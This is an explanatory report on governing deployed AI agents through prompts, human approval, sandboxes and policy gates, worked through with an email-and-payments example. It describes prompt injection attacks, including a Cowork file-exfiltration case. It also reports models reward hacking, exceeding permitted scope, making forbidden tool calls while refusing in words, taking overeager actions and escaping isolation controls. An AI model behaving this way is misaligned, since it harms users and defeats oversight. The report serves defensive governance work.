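# Governance of deployed AI agents: from trusting behaviour to verifying it

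## What a deployed agent is, and what a guarantee about it has to state

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that the text it generates causes actions in other systems, such as sending an email, moving money between accounts or changing a file. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude developer Anthropic, defines an agent as self-directed, meaning that it works out its own steps towards a goal and picks its own tools instead of following a fixed script. Agents now work in customer service, healthcare and software engineering. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of their actions in these fields cannot be undone. Governing a deployed agent means setting rules for its actions, enforcing them, and checking whether it complied.

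Organisations that run agents increasingly place external limits on what a model can do instead of trusting it to follow its instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, calls for constraints that agents cannot override. Some developers and researchers go further and say they can prove how their agents behave.

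### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program, called the harness, surrounds the model. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the arguments each one takes, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments. A typical call in Codex names the tool `shell` and passes it the command `cat README.md`, which displays a file.

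The harness, not the model, runs that command. It then appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which produces another tool call or a final message. A single user request can set off hundreds of such calls.

In this arrangement, another program can intervene between the model's output and its effect. The contents of a web page or an incoming email also enter the same prompt as the deployer's instructions, so a stranger who can get text into that prompt can try to steer the agent's next call. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email with hidden instructions for an agent that monitors an inbox.

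*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes agent behaviour as non-deterministic and path-dependent, meaning that the same agent can take different actions on the same task and that each action depends on what came before. One good run is therefore only weak evidence that the next run will also be good.

### An email and payments assistant

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, follows an assistant that sends email and makes payments for a user. A slightly adapted version of it is simple enough to reason about exactly. The assistant can read the user's inbox, and it has two tools with outside effects, `send_email(recipient, body)` and `transfer(recipient, amount)`. Its deployer sets three rules:

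- P1: never email personal data to an unapproved recipient.
- P2: never send one recipient more than 500 euros a day.
- P3: send nothing after the user revokes access.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the invoices that came in overnight. It reads the inbox, transfers 300 euros to a plumber, emails the plumber a confirmation, finds a second invoice from the same plumber and transfers another 250 euros. That ordered record of actions is the trace of the run. The second transfer breaks P2, although neither payment exceeds 500 euros, so checking each action separately would miss the violation. A checker has to keep a running total for each recipient and needs a clock that the agent cannot alter.

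All three rules are safety properties, meaning that every violation occurs at some definite point in the trace. Violations of P2 and P3 can be recognised from amounts, recipients, times and a revocation, all of which a system can record. P1 depends on whether the body of an email contains personal data, which can't be determined from a log entry. Ray assigns that question to a judge, which is a model or classifier that estimates the answer and is sometimes wrong. The question is easy when an email gives a customer's name and diagnosis, and harder when it mentions "the patient we discussed on Tuesday".

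### Three places for a limit

The deployer can try to hold the assistant to these rules inside the model, at the action, or in the environment.

Limits in the model come from training and written instructions. The deployer can put P1 to P3 in the prompt, and the model's developer can train it to follow such instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that because models are probabilistic, these measures shape what an agent tends to do but not what it can do. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, similarly argue that text cannot make an agent comply, because the agent may make a mistake, be redirected by something it reads, or work for a party with other interests. In their view, training makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it.

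A limit at the action is a gate, a program outside the model that allows, blocks or alters each tool call before it takes effect. For P2, the gate stores how much each recipient has received that day. When the model proposes the second transfer, the gate adds 250 to the stored 300, gets 550, and blocks the transfer. The bank never receives the order, and the model gets an error message instead of a receipt. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) separates the record of calls the agent proposed from the record of calls the system executed. Here the proposed calls break P2 but the executed calls do not, so whether the agent "complied" depends on which record is meant.

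Containment limits the agent through its environment, using sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), withheld credentials and blocked network routes. It suits P3 because, when the user revokes access, the bank and the mail service can cancel the assistant's credentials, and every later call fails whatever the model writes. It suits P1 less well. The deployer could configure the mail server to deliver only to approved addresses, which enforces P1 without any judgement about personal data but also stops harmless mail to everyone else. Rules that avoid relying on fallible judgement often block more than they need to in this way.

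An agent may be able to do things it tends not to do. If P2 is only in its instructions, the assistant might go for years without overpaying anyone and still be able to send 10,000 euros tomorrow. A gate removes that ability if every route to the bank passes through it. If the assistant can also open a browser and log in with the user's saved password, it can bypass the limit. Coverage is also partial in Codex, where, according to Bolin, the sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex itself supplies, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own restrictions. The harness also describes the sandbox to the model in the prompt, which can influence only what the model attempts, while the sandbox itself determines what a command can reach.

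Anthropic recommends designing containment first and then steering the model. Steering still matters because containment doesn't determine what an agent does within its limits. For example, an assistant with a gate that enforces P2 perfectly can still pay 400 euros to the wrong plumber every day.

### The five parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a claim that a stated property holds of a stated object, under stated assumptions and with a stated strength. It also has an audience, the people who can check it. Claims about agents often omit several of these elements, which matters more than it would for a simpler product because an agent has many parts that a claim could refer to.

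The property has to be precise enough for a machine to check a trace against it, and P2 is not quite that precise. "A day" could mean a calendar day or any period of 24 hours, "one recipient" could mean a person or an account number, and the 500 euros may or may not include fees. A specification settles these points, and each way of settling them yields a different property. Agreement between a trace and the specification is called conformance. A trace can conform without achieving what the rule was meant to achieve. If the specification counts by account number, for example, a plumber with two accounts can receive 1,000 euros in a day. Ciliberto and colleagues formally distinguish conformance from achieving the intended result. Their contract constrains the system's records, and they need further conditions before it protects anything in the world, because a payment recorded as within budget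 does not show that the payment service added no charge of its own.

A guarantee may cover the model, the gate, a plan, a single run or the whole deployment. Huang defines a deployment as the model with its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment, including the users, and notes that changing any of these may change the runs. A claim about a deployment may therefore no longer hold after the vendor updates the model or somebody adds a tool. *Assurance cases*, the structured arguments engineers use to justify safety claims, address this by naming versions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes that such a case identify the system and model versions, the range of tasks, the tools and the operating conditions, and state which changes require a new check.

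It is easy to confuse the different objects a guarantee can cover. Somebody can check a planned sequence of actions in advance, but the assistant may depart from it after reading the next email. A clean log covers only one run. A proof about a gate's code covers only the gate. Siddique, who builds a governance toolkit, concedes in *20 Hard Questions About AI Agent Governance That Nobody Is Asking* that its tests show that the policy layer works, not that the agent is safe.

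Assumptions set out what the rest of the world must supply. Engineers write such claims as assume–guarantee contracts, and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies the form to agents with an example about refunds. The assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorisation information; the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If A is the set of behaviours that fit the assumption and G the set that fit the guarantee, a component with possible behaviours M satisfies the contract when

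M ⊆ G ∪ Ā,

where Ā stands for everything outside A. Each possible behaviour must meet the guarantee or fall outside the assumption. The second half of that condition is easy to overlook. If the policy service supplies a wrong limit and the agent refunds far too much, the contract remains satisfied, and the customer who relied on it has lost money all the same.

P2 assumes that every transfer passes through the gate, that the clock is right, and that the gate's total is still correct when the payment goes out. Suppose the total stands at 200 euros and two transfers of 300 arrive together. If the gate checks each one against the same total, each reaches exactly 500 and passes, and the day's payments come to 800. P3 assumes that the records are up to date. A user who revokes access by telephone has revoked it, but the gate cannot act on the revocation until someone enters it. Ciliberto and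 colleagues propose recording which party agrees to answer for each remaining assumption.

Guarantees range in strength from "always" to "usually", with several grades between. Huang sorts the results of checking methods into exact claims, claims about a named test suite, bounds on a risk, and descriptive findings. The word "guarantee" alone does not show which grade is meant. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use it for a bound on the probability that a property holds, which they distinguish from a deterministic proof. Ciliberto and colleagues use it for a theorem that covers every agent, including malicious ones. A probabilistic guarantee also has to state whether the probability is per tool call or per run. If each tool call independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a rule, a run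 of 200 calls would have about an 18% chance of at least one violation. The guarantee must also state which kinds of runs it covers, because a rate measured on ordinary invoices may not hold for invoices that an attacker has written.

Who can check the claim depends on what information each party has. The agent has the text of its run so far, a gate has that text and the proposed action, and an assessor has the log once the run is over. Huang proves that if two runs look identical to any one of these checkers, but one breaks the rule and the other doesn't, no method limited to that checker's information can judge both correctly. An operator with the source code and the logs can examine a claim that a user with only a monthly statement must take on trust. Ciliberto and colleagues design for people who cannot inspect the agent. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, and both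 sides verify which enforcement software is running before they sign.

### "I can prove my agent behaves"

A developer who says this may have solid evidence, but the listener cannot tell what it is because the statement specifies none of the five parts. The table compares this statement with a claim about P2 that specifies all five.

| Part | Open in "I can prove my agent behaves" | Fixed in a claim about P2 |
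|---|---|---|
| Property | Which rules, and in what exact form | Transfers to any one account number total at most 500 euros per calendar day, fees excluded |
| Object | The model, the gate, one tested run or everything together | All executed transfers in one named version of the deployment |
| Assumptions | What else has to work | The gate holds the only banking credential, handles one transfer at a time, and has a correct clock and payment record |
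| Strength | Without exception, at some rate, or in the tests so far | In every run, whatever the model proposes |
| Audience | Who could confirm it | Anyone with the gate's code can recheck the proof; only the operator can confirm that this code is running and that no second credential exists |

A developer could plausibly prove the claim in the right-hand column, but it covers much less than the sentence that prompted it. It leaves out P1 and does not establish whether the plumber was owed the money, which is probably the first thing the user would want to know.

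## Relying on the model and on human approval

An organisation can also run agents without external limits, relying on the developer to train the model to behave well, the deployer to write its rules into the prompt, and a person to approve each consequential action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started out this way. It could read files freely but had to ask its user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers, who could read the commands they were approving.

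Relying on the model and on human approval needs no specification and covers tasks that nobody planned for. It works if training produces a model that rarely breaks rules, if written rules govern the model's actions as well as its words, and if people notice the violations that still occur. Evidence from 2026 supports the first condition fairly well for the best models. The evidence is weaker for the condition about written rules and weakest for the one about people noticing violations.

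### How often trained models go wrong

In May 2026 Anthropic published results for its model Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark. Single attempts succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt them as they went, the success rate rose to 5–6%. The higher figure is probably the better guide for an assistant that reads a public inbox, since a stranger can send it as many emails as they like. To adapt an attack, though, the stranger needs some sign of how the last one went.

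Newer models resist injection attacks better. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Without the classifier, the average success rate was 0.09%, so most of the resistance came from the models' training. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.83% of attempts with a comparable reviewer and 19.03% without one. However, Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Opus 4.7, not against any of these models. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an outside researcher's attack that succeeded in three of five runs against one of the same Claude models in auto mode.

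Models also break rules when nobody is attacking them. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December. One of the tracker's tests measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a weakness in how a task is checked instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so how far a deployer can trust a model depends heavily on which model it is. The tracker's injection results span a wider range, from 2.3% to 94.3%.

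Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and publishes the results, which makes them easier to check than a developer's internal figures. However, it also sells monitoring products for agents. The cheating rates presumably apply only to tasks that offer a shortcut.

### Whether written rules govern actions

Like Ciliberto and colleagues, Bhardwaj argues in *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) that neither a prompt nor training can enforce a deployer's own rules. Bhardwaj has a patent pending on an alternative, and so has an interest in this conclusion, but other evidence supports it. Microsoft, for instance, reports a violation rate of 26.67% for prompt-based rules.

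The UK government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of models' hacking skills. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope permitted by the written rules or did something they explicitly prohibited. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but all five did, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, so at least some violations did not come from overlooking the rules.

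Users have reported similar cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 290 reported incidents, including several in which a coding agent saved changes to a project's history despite a written instruction never to do so. One user blamed long sessions, in which earlier rules seemed to drop out of the model's context. These reports cannot show how often agents break instructions, because people rarely file a report when an agent follows them.

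*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) is a controlled study of whether a model that refuses a harmful request in words also refuses it in its tool calls. Safety tests usually check the words. The researchers gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. Each field had seven scenarios with requests for forbidden data or actions, most of them using jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's training. The researchers ran each scenario with neutral standing instructions, with instructions to check authorisation and protect personal data, and with instructions that encouraged tool use. A fixed program decided whether a call was forbidden, so the main measure did not depend on a judge. The study yielded 17,420 usable runs, including 3,887 with legitimate requests as a control.

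The table shows the percentage of runs on the forbidden requests in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral instructions | Safety instructions | Tool-encouraging instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

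Safety instructions improved all six models, but GPT-5.2 still attempted a forbidden call in more than a quarter of runs with them. A deployer who read only the final messages would have missed some forbidden calls. In 219 of roughly 4,500 runs with safety instructions, the model made a forbidden call and then refused in its final message. Among runs that ended in a refusal, the share with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude with safety instructions to 79.3% for GPT-5.2 with instructions that encouraged tool use.

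Claude's lead comes largely from using tools less: with neutral instructions, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. When Cartagena and Teixeira counted only runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of them. A model might also have fetched the data, recognised what it was and then declined to show it, which is a smaller failure than leaking it. The results date from February 2026, and developers have since replaced most of these models.

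Later studies tested open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that 33.6% of harmful tool calls came in the same turn as a written refusal, before the model could have seen any result. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' responses to the same harmful requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools. Compared with neutral instructions, safety instructions cut the rate from 25% to 3% in one model, but only from 63% to 39% in another.

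Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that developers train refusals mostly on text, and that choosing a tool call partly bypasses that training. Gupta and colleagues found some evidence for this in the internal activity of five models. A pattern associated with refusal was weaker in four of them when tools were available, and a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the pattern prevented only some of those calls, mainly by stopping the models from using tools at all. Training can probably narrow the gap further. In a small trial in *Before Retrieval Begins*, teaching models 80 written refusals also reduced harmful calls in some of them.

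### What people notice when they approve

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is more informative. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

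The testers had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces these prompts, so developers at work may well do better than 13.6%. But the decline over a session is consistent with the usual explanation, approval fatigue, in which people who see many harmless requests in a row pay less attention to each one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners decide what to permit, adds delivery pressure and habit as reasons for repeated approval. It warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, which matters for systems that set future permissions based on past approvals.

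Some users watch the agent and interrupt it when needed instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found less careful review of approval requests among developers who watch an agent's output and step in when needed. Only 20% of the developers it covers logged or audited their agents' actions. Interrupting works well enough when the user can undo a bad edit, but it comes too late for a bank transfer.

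Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve a command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which the command was exactly what the user had asked for. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote source code; in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The user could not have predicted either effect from the text of the command. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 incidents. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of these and uninformative prompts in 31; some incidents involved both.

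*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the more general point that an action may not contain the information a person needs when deciding whether to approve it. For example, a prompt to approve the assistant's second payment to the plumber would not show the first.

### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue mainly with a sandbox, which cut approval prompts by 84%, and auto mode. Auto mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, uses fixed rules to allow harmless actions such as reading files. For riskier actions, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. A fast first check leans towards blocking, and a slower one reviews whatever the first flags. In the terms of the previous section, auto mode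 is a gate that relies on a judge.

Auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. This figure rests on only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Auto mode also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The first check alone would have missed only 6.6% of overeager actions instead of 17%, but would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not clearly authorise overwriting its history.

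Auto mode seems weakest when consent is ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, which led to 253 actions. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked, but it stopped 89% of the blatantly dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. A catch rate for such a system therefore means little without a description of the test cases.

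Auto mode did far better than the testers, who were probably typical of people who click through prompts. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse than a person who reads every request closely, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How small rates add up

The earlier figure of an 18% chance of a violation in 200 tool calls comes from a general formula. If each action breaks a rule with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in n actions is

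1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 0.1% is only illustrative, because Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.7 is a rate per attack and most actions face no attack. The same reasoning applies to cheating. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that because agents have chances to cheat many times a day, developers should aim for a rate "very close to 0%".

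An agent's failures are probably not independent, because whatever causes one failure often causes others. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful request that looked routine. The agent carried it out in 24 of 25 repeats. An agent with such a weakness fails almost every time it receives that request, even though it may never fail on ordinary work.

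If failures cluster in this way, the 63% estimate is too high. Suppose something in 1% of runs leads the agent to break a rule on a tenth of its actions, and the agent breaks no rules in the other 99%. The average violation rate is still 0.1% per action, but only about 1% of 1,000-action runs contain any violations, with around 100 in each. Clustering makes a run without violations more likely, but the expected number of violations is the same as if failures were independent, so the agent is no safer on average.

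The two results for Opus 4.7 allow a rough check of whether attempts succeed independently. If they did, and each had a 0.1% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed in 9.5% of cases. The measured figure was 5% to 6%, even though the attackers could adapt. Successes clustering in certain cases could explain the gap, but so could rounding, since a true rate of 0.06% gives 5.8%.

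An error in the 0.1% figure could easily matter more than clustering. If testers measured that rate on ordinary tasks, it no longer applies once an attacker finds a message that works, because the attacker can send that message to every deployment of the same model.

### What trained judgement contributes

A deployer who adds external limits still needs a well-trained model, because fixed rules cover only the cases somebody thought of. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public website instead. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both. Somebody could write a rule against each of these afterwards, but it is harder to see how a rule could handle a third case, in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried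 to delete the job with the closest name. Whether this was allowed depended on which job the user meant and who owned it.

Judging content raises the same difficulty. A trained model can often make a good guess at whether an email breaks P1 or an invoice is genuine, which a gate that compares amounts and recipients can't do.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested instructions together with a gate that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. Switching on the gate had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the study could have missed a difference of less than about 10 percentage points. The gate did reduce the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and personal data reached its answer, by 6 to 31 points with neutral instructions and by 2 to 13 with safety instructions. The safety instructions had already prevented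 some of these leaks, so there were fewer left for the gate to stop, and it stopped some of those.

Human approval may also work better when people face fewer, larger questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the agent's plans. Some of the plan rejections surely concern quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. For the payments assistant, the user could approve the morning's list of invoices once, while a gate keeps the running totals for P2 and the model flags any invoice that looks wrong.

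## Limits outside the model: containment and action gates

Training the model and asking a person to approve its actions both make a harmful action less likely, but neither limits the damage if one happens anyway. Anthropic argues that better models and safeguards have lowered the chance of a failure, while the possible damage has grown with the access companies give their agents. In May 2025 Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but a year later that access was routine.

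Over the same period, teams became able to install limits outside the model instead of building their own. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released a preview of a gate for its agent platform, AgentCore, in December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and made it generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Microsoft (2026) launched a free gate, the Agent Governance Toolkit, in April. In June it added the Agent Control Specification, which standardises where checks take place in the agent loop.

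AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that deployers should treat the model as untrusted, because it does not reliably separate commands from data and so can't be responsible for enforcing its own limits. Fixing the agent's steps in advance would remove the uncertainty, but also most of the reason for using a model. Requiring human approval for every step leads to approval fatigue.

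The 26.67% violation rate for prompt-based rules mentioned earlier comes from a small internal test described in Microsoft's *Securing MCP* (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to tools). The rules were violated in response to 12 of 45 adversarial prompts, and Microsoft concludes that a model's obedience to instructions should not count as a security boundary on its own. Its customers had been adding their own classifiers and custom checks, which were scattered through their code. They also had to rewrite the same rule for each agent framework, and their security teams had no single place to audit the checks.

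### Containment in three Claude products

Anthropic contains Claude differently in each of its three main agent products. The chat product claude.ai runs code in a container, a closed-off compartment on a server. Claude Code uses a sandbox, a set of restrictions the user's operating system places on the commands the agent runs. Claude Cowork, which does general office work, runs code in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. The table is adapted from Anthropic's comparison.

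| Product | What a failure can damage | Start-up cost | Must the user judge commands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | The container on Anthropic's server | Starting a container | No |
| Claude Code | The project folder on the user's machine | Low | Yes |
| Claude Cowork | The folders the user has shared with the VM | Booting a full VM | No |

In claude.ai, the agent's code runs in a container separate from the user's computer, and the container's files disappear when the session ends. Anthropic mainly has to protect its own servers and keep customers' sessions apart. This setup makes the agent less useful because its code can't work on the files on the user's machine or keep a workspace from one session to the next.

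A coding agent needs more access than that. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network access by default. Most commands can run within those limits without the user's approval, which explains the 84% fall in permission prompts. That figure does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stops.

Commands can also bypass the sandbox. A program outside it decides whether to apply it to each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can lead that program to run a command unrestricted. Permission to read files can be dangerous too. In the internal phishing exercise described earlier, the harmful request had Claude read an employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that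 only controls in the environment could have stopped it, by blocking the outgoing message or keeping the credentials file out of reach.

Anthropic does not expect Cowork's users to understand shell commands, so it gave the product a stricter boundary. The VM contains only two folders from the user's computer: the one the user has chosen and one of Claude settings. The user's credentials stay outside the VM, which instead gets a single-session token with reduced permissions. The token can be cancelled without affecting the user's own login. Cowork can also mount a folder as read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them.

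At first, Cowork's whole agent loop ran inside the VM, and no outside program could grant exceptions. But whenever the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the loop out and kept only code execution inside, which it considers a minor loss of security. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some of them need to communicate with other programs on the user's machine. This seems to weaken security more, because the VM doesn't restrict those servers and administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

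### What containment lets through

A report from outside Anthropic showed how an attacker could get data out of Cowork without breaching the VM. Cowork's list of permitted network destinations included Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. An attacker could plant a file in the user's folder containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

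Anthropic now treats each address on such a list as granting access to every function available there. It fixed the problem by adding a second filter inside the VM, which passes a request to Anthropic only if the request carries that VM's own session token. The filter has to run inside the VM because, on the server side, a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's.

The payments assistant would face the same problem. If its sandbox allows traffic to the bank, it allows every operation the bank offers at that address, which might include adding payees or raising the account's limits as well as making transfers. A filter that checks only destinations also can't distinguish a transfer of 50 euros from one of 5,000.

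Isolation also made the agent harder for Anthropic's customers to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which checks running programs for signs of an attack. This software detects Cowork's VM only as a single process and cannot inspect the activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

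In Anthropic's experience, mature components such as the VM software held, but the network filter it had written itself failed. More established boundaries may also fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in an internal evaluation that July got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. A claim about containment therefore assumes that the boundary has no flaw the agent can find and use. That assumption becomes harder to defend as models improve because, as Anthropic observes, more capable models are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal.

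### One transfer through a gate

A gate can tell apart two calls to the same destination because it reads their contents. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes the sequence in AgentCore for a refund. For the assistant's second payment to the plumber, the sequence would run as follows.

1. **Interception.** The model proposes a transfer of 250 euros to the plumber. The harness sends the call to the AgentCore Gateway, a separate service between the agent and its tools, together with a login token that identifies the user.
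2. **Request.** The gateway combines the two into an authorisation request with four parts: who is asking (from the token), which tool they want, which gateway the call came through, and the call's arguments.
3. **Policy lookup.** A policy engine finds the rules that apply to that user, tool and gateway, and tests their conditions.
4. **Verdict.** The engine returns "allow" or "deny".
5. **Execution.** If the verdict is "allow", the gateway passes the call to the bank's tool. If it is "deny", the bank receives nothing and the agent gets a refusal.
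6. **Log.** The system records the decision in either case.

A deployer could write P2 for such a gate like this:

```
permit transfer(recipient, amount)
when paid_today(recipient) + amount <= 500
```

The second payment to the plumber fails this condition. The rule above simplifies what a deployer would write in Cedar, AWS's policy language. AWS's example permits a named user to process refunds when `context.input.amount < 500`, which limits each refund separately.

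P2 also needs `paid_today`, which has to come from a record that the agent can't edit, just as the user's identity comes from the login token. The model writes the arguments of the call, including the amount. A false amount does no harm here, because the gateway sends the bank the same figure that it checked. But if `paid_today` were also an argument, the model could write 0 every time and P2 would never block anything.

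Ordinary Cedar rules use only the current request. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes an extension called Dogwood, whose rules can also use earlier calls in the same session. However, InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that such rules can take longer to evaluate and lose Cedar's formal analysis.

AWS demonstrates the basic mechanism with a healthcare agent in *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. A logged-in patient asks for their own record and gets it, then asks for another patient's and is refused. The model, the agent's code and the tool are the same both times. Only the patient number in the request differs, and it no longer matches the one in the login token.

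### Defaults, prohibitions and errors

The rule for P2 states only when a transfer is allowed. That is enough because Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, which is called default deny. If somebody gives the assistant a new tool for setting up standing orders, the assistant can't use it until somebody else writes a rule that allows it. Without default deny, the assistant could use the new tool to get around P2 as soon as it was added.

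Prohibitions take precedence over permissions. If one rule forbids a request, the gate denies it however many other rules permit it, and the order of the rules makes no difference. P3 fits this form:

```
forbid every action
when access_revoked(user)
```

A colleague who later writes a broad permission for a new tool cannot accidentally restore a revoked assistant's access. P3 still depends on up-to-date records, and a login token issued before the revocation would not reflect it.

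Precedence can also produce results that nobody intended. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together they block every refund for gold customers. The tool Cedar Analysis translates the rules into logical formulas and finds such conflicts before the rules take effect. It also compares old and new versions of a rule. In another example, a shop gives bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and somebody changes the exception so that it applies only to orders above 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items now qualifies for the discount, even though the added condition seems to make the rule stricter.

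The analysis compares rules with one another but doesn't check whether they match what the deployer meant. The healthcare example has a small mismatch. AWS wants to block appointment searches outside 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., and its rule forbids them when the hour is below 9 or above 21. At 9:30 p.m. the hour is 21, so the rule doesn't block the search. A gate that enforced this rule exactly would allow searches for an hour longer than intended every evening.

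Default deny covers requests that no rule mentions, but a check can also fail before it reaches a decision, for example because the policy engine crashes or the payment record does not respond. A gate fails open if it then lets the call through, and fails closed if it blocks the call. If the payments assistant's gate failed open, an outage of the payment record would suspend P2. Microsoft's toolkit denies the action when a policy check hits a runtime error, and the Agent Control Specification also fails closed if the policy, the supporting evidence or the verdict cannot be processed. AgentCore rejects a request without a session number if any of its rules depends on the session's history. When a gate fails closed, however, a fault in it can also stop the agent's legitimate work.

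AgentCore has a trial mode, LOG_ONLY, in which the gateway records what it would have decided but blocks nothing. Deployers can use it to find rules that would obstruct ordinary work. But a gateway in this mode enforces none of its rules, even if they are complete and correct, so anyone relying on the gateway needs to know which mode it is in.

### Microsoft's toolkit and specification

AgentCore's gateway is a separate service between the agent and its tools, whereas Microsoft's toolkit runs inside the agent's own program. The toolkit attaches to the extension points of popular frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI, where the framework lets other code run, so developers can add it without rewriting their agents.

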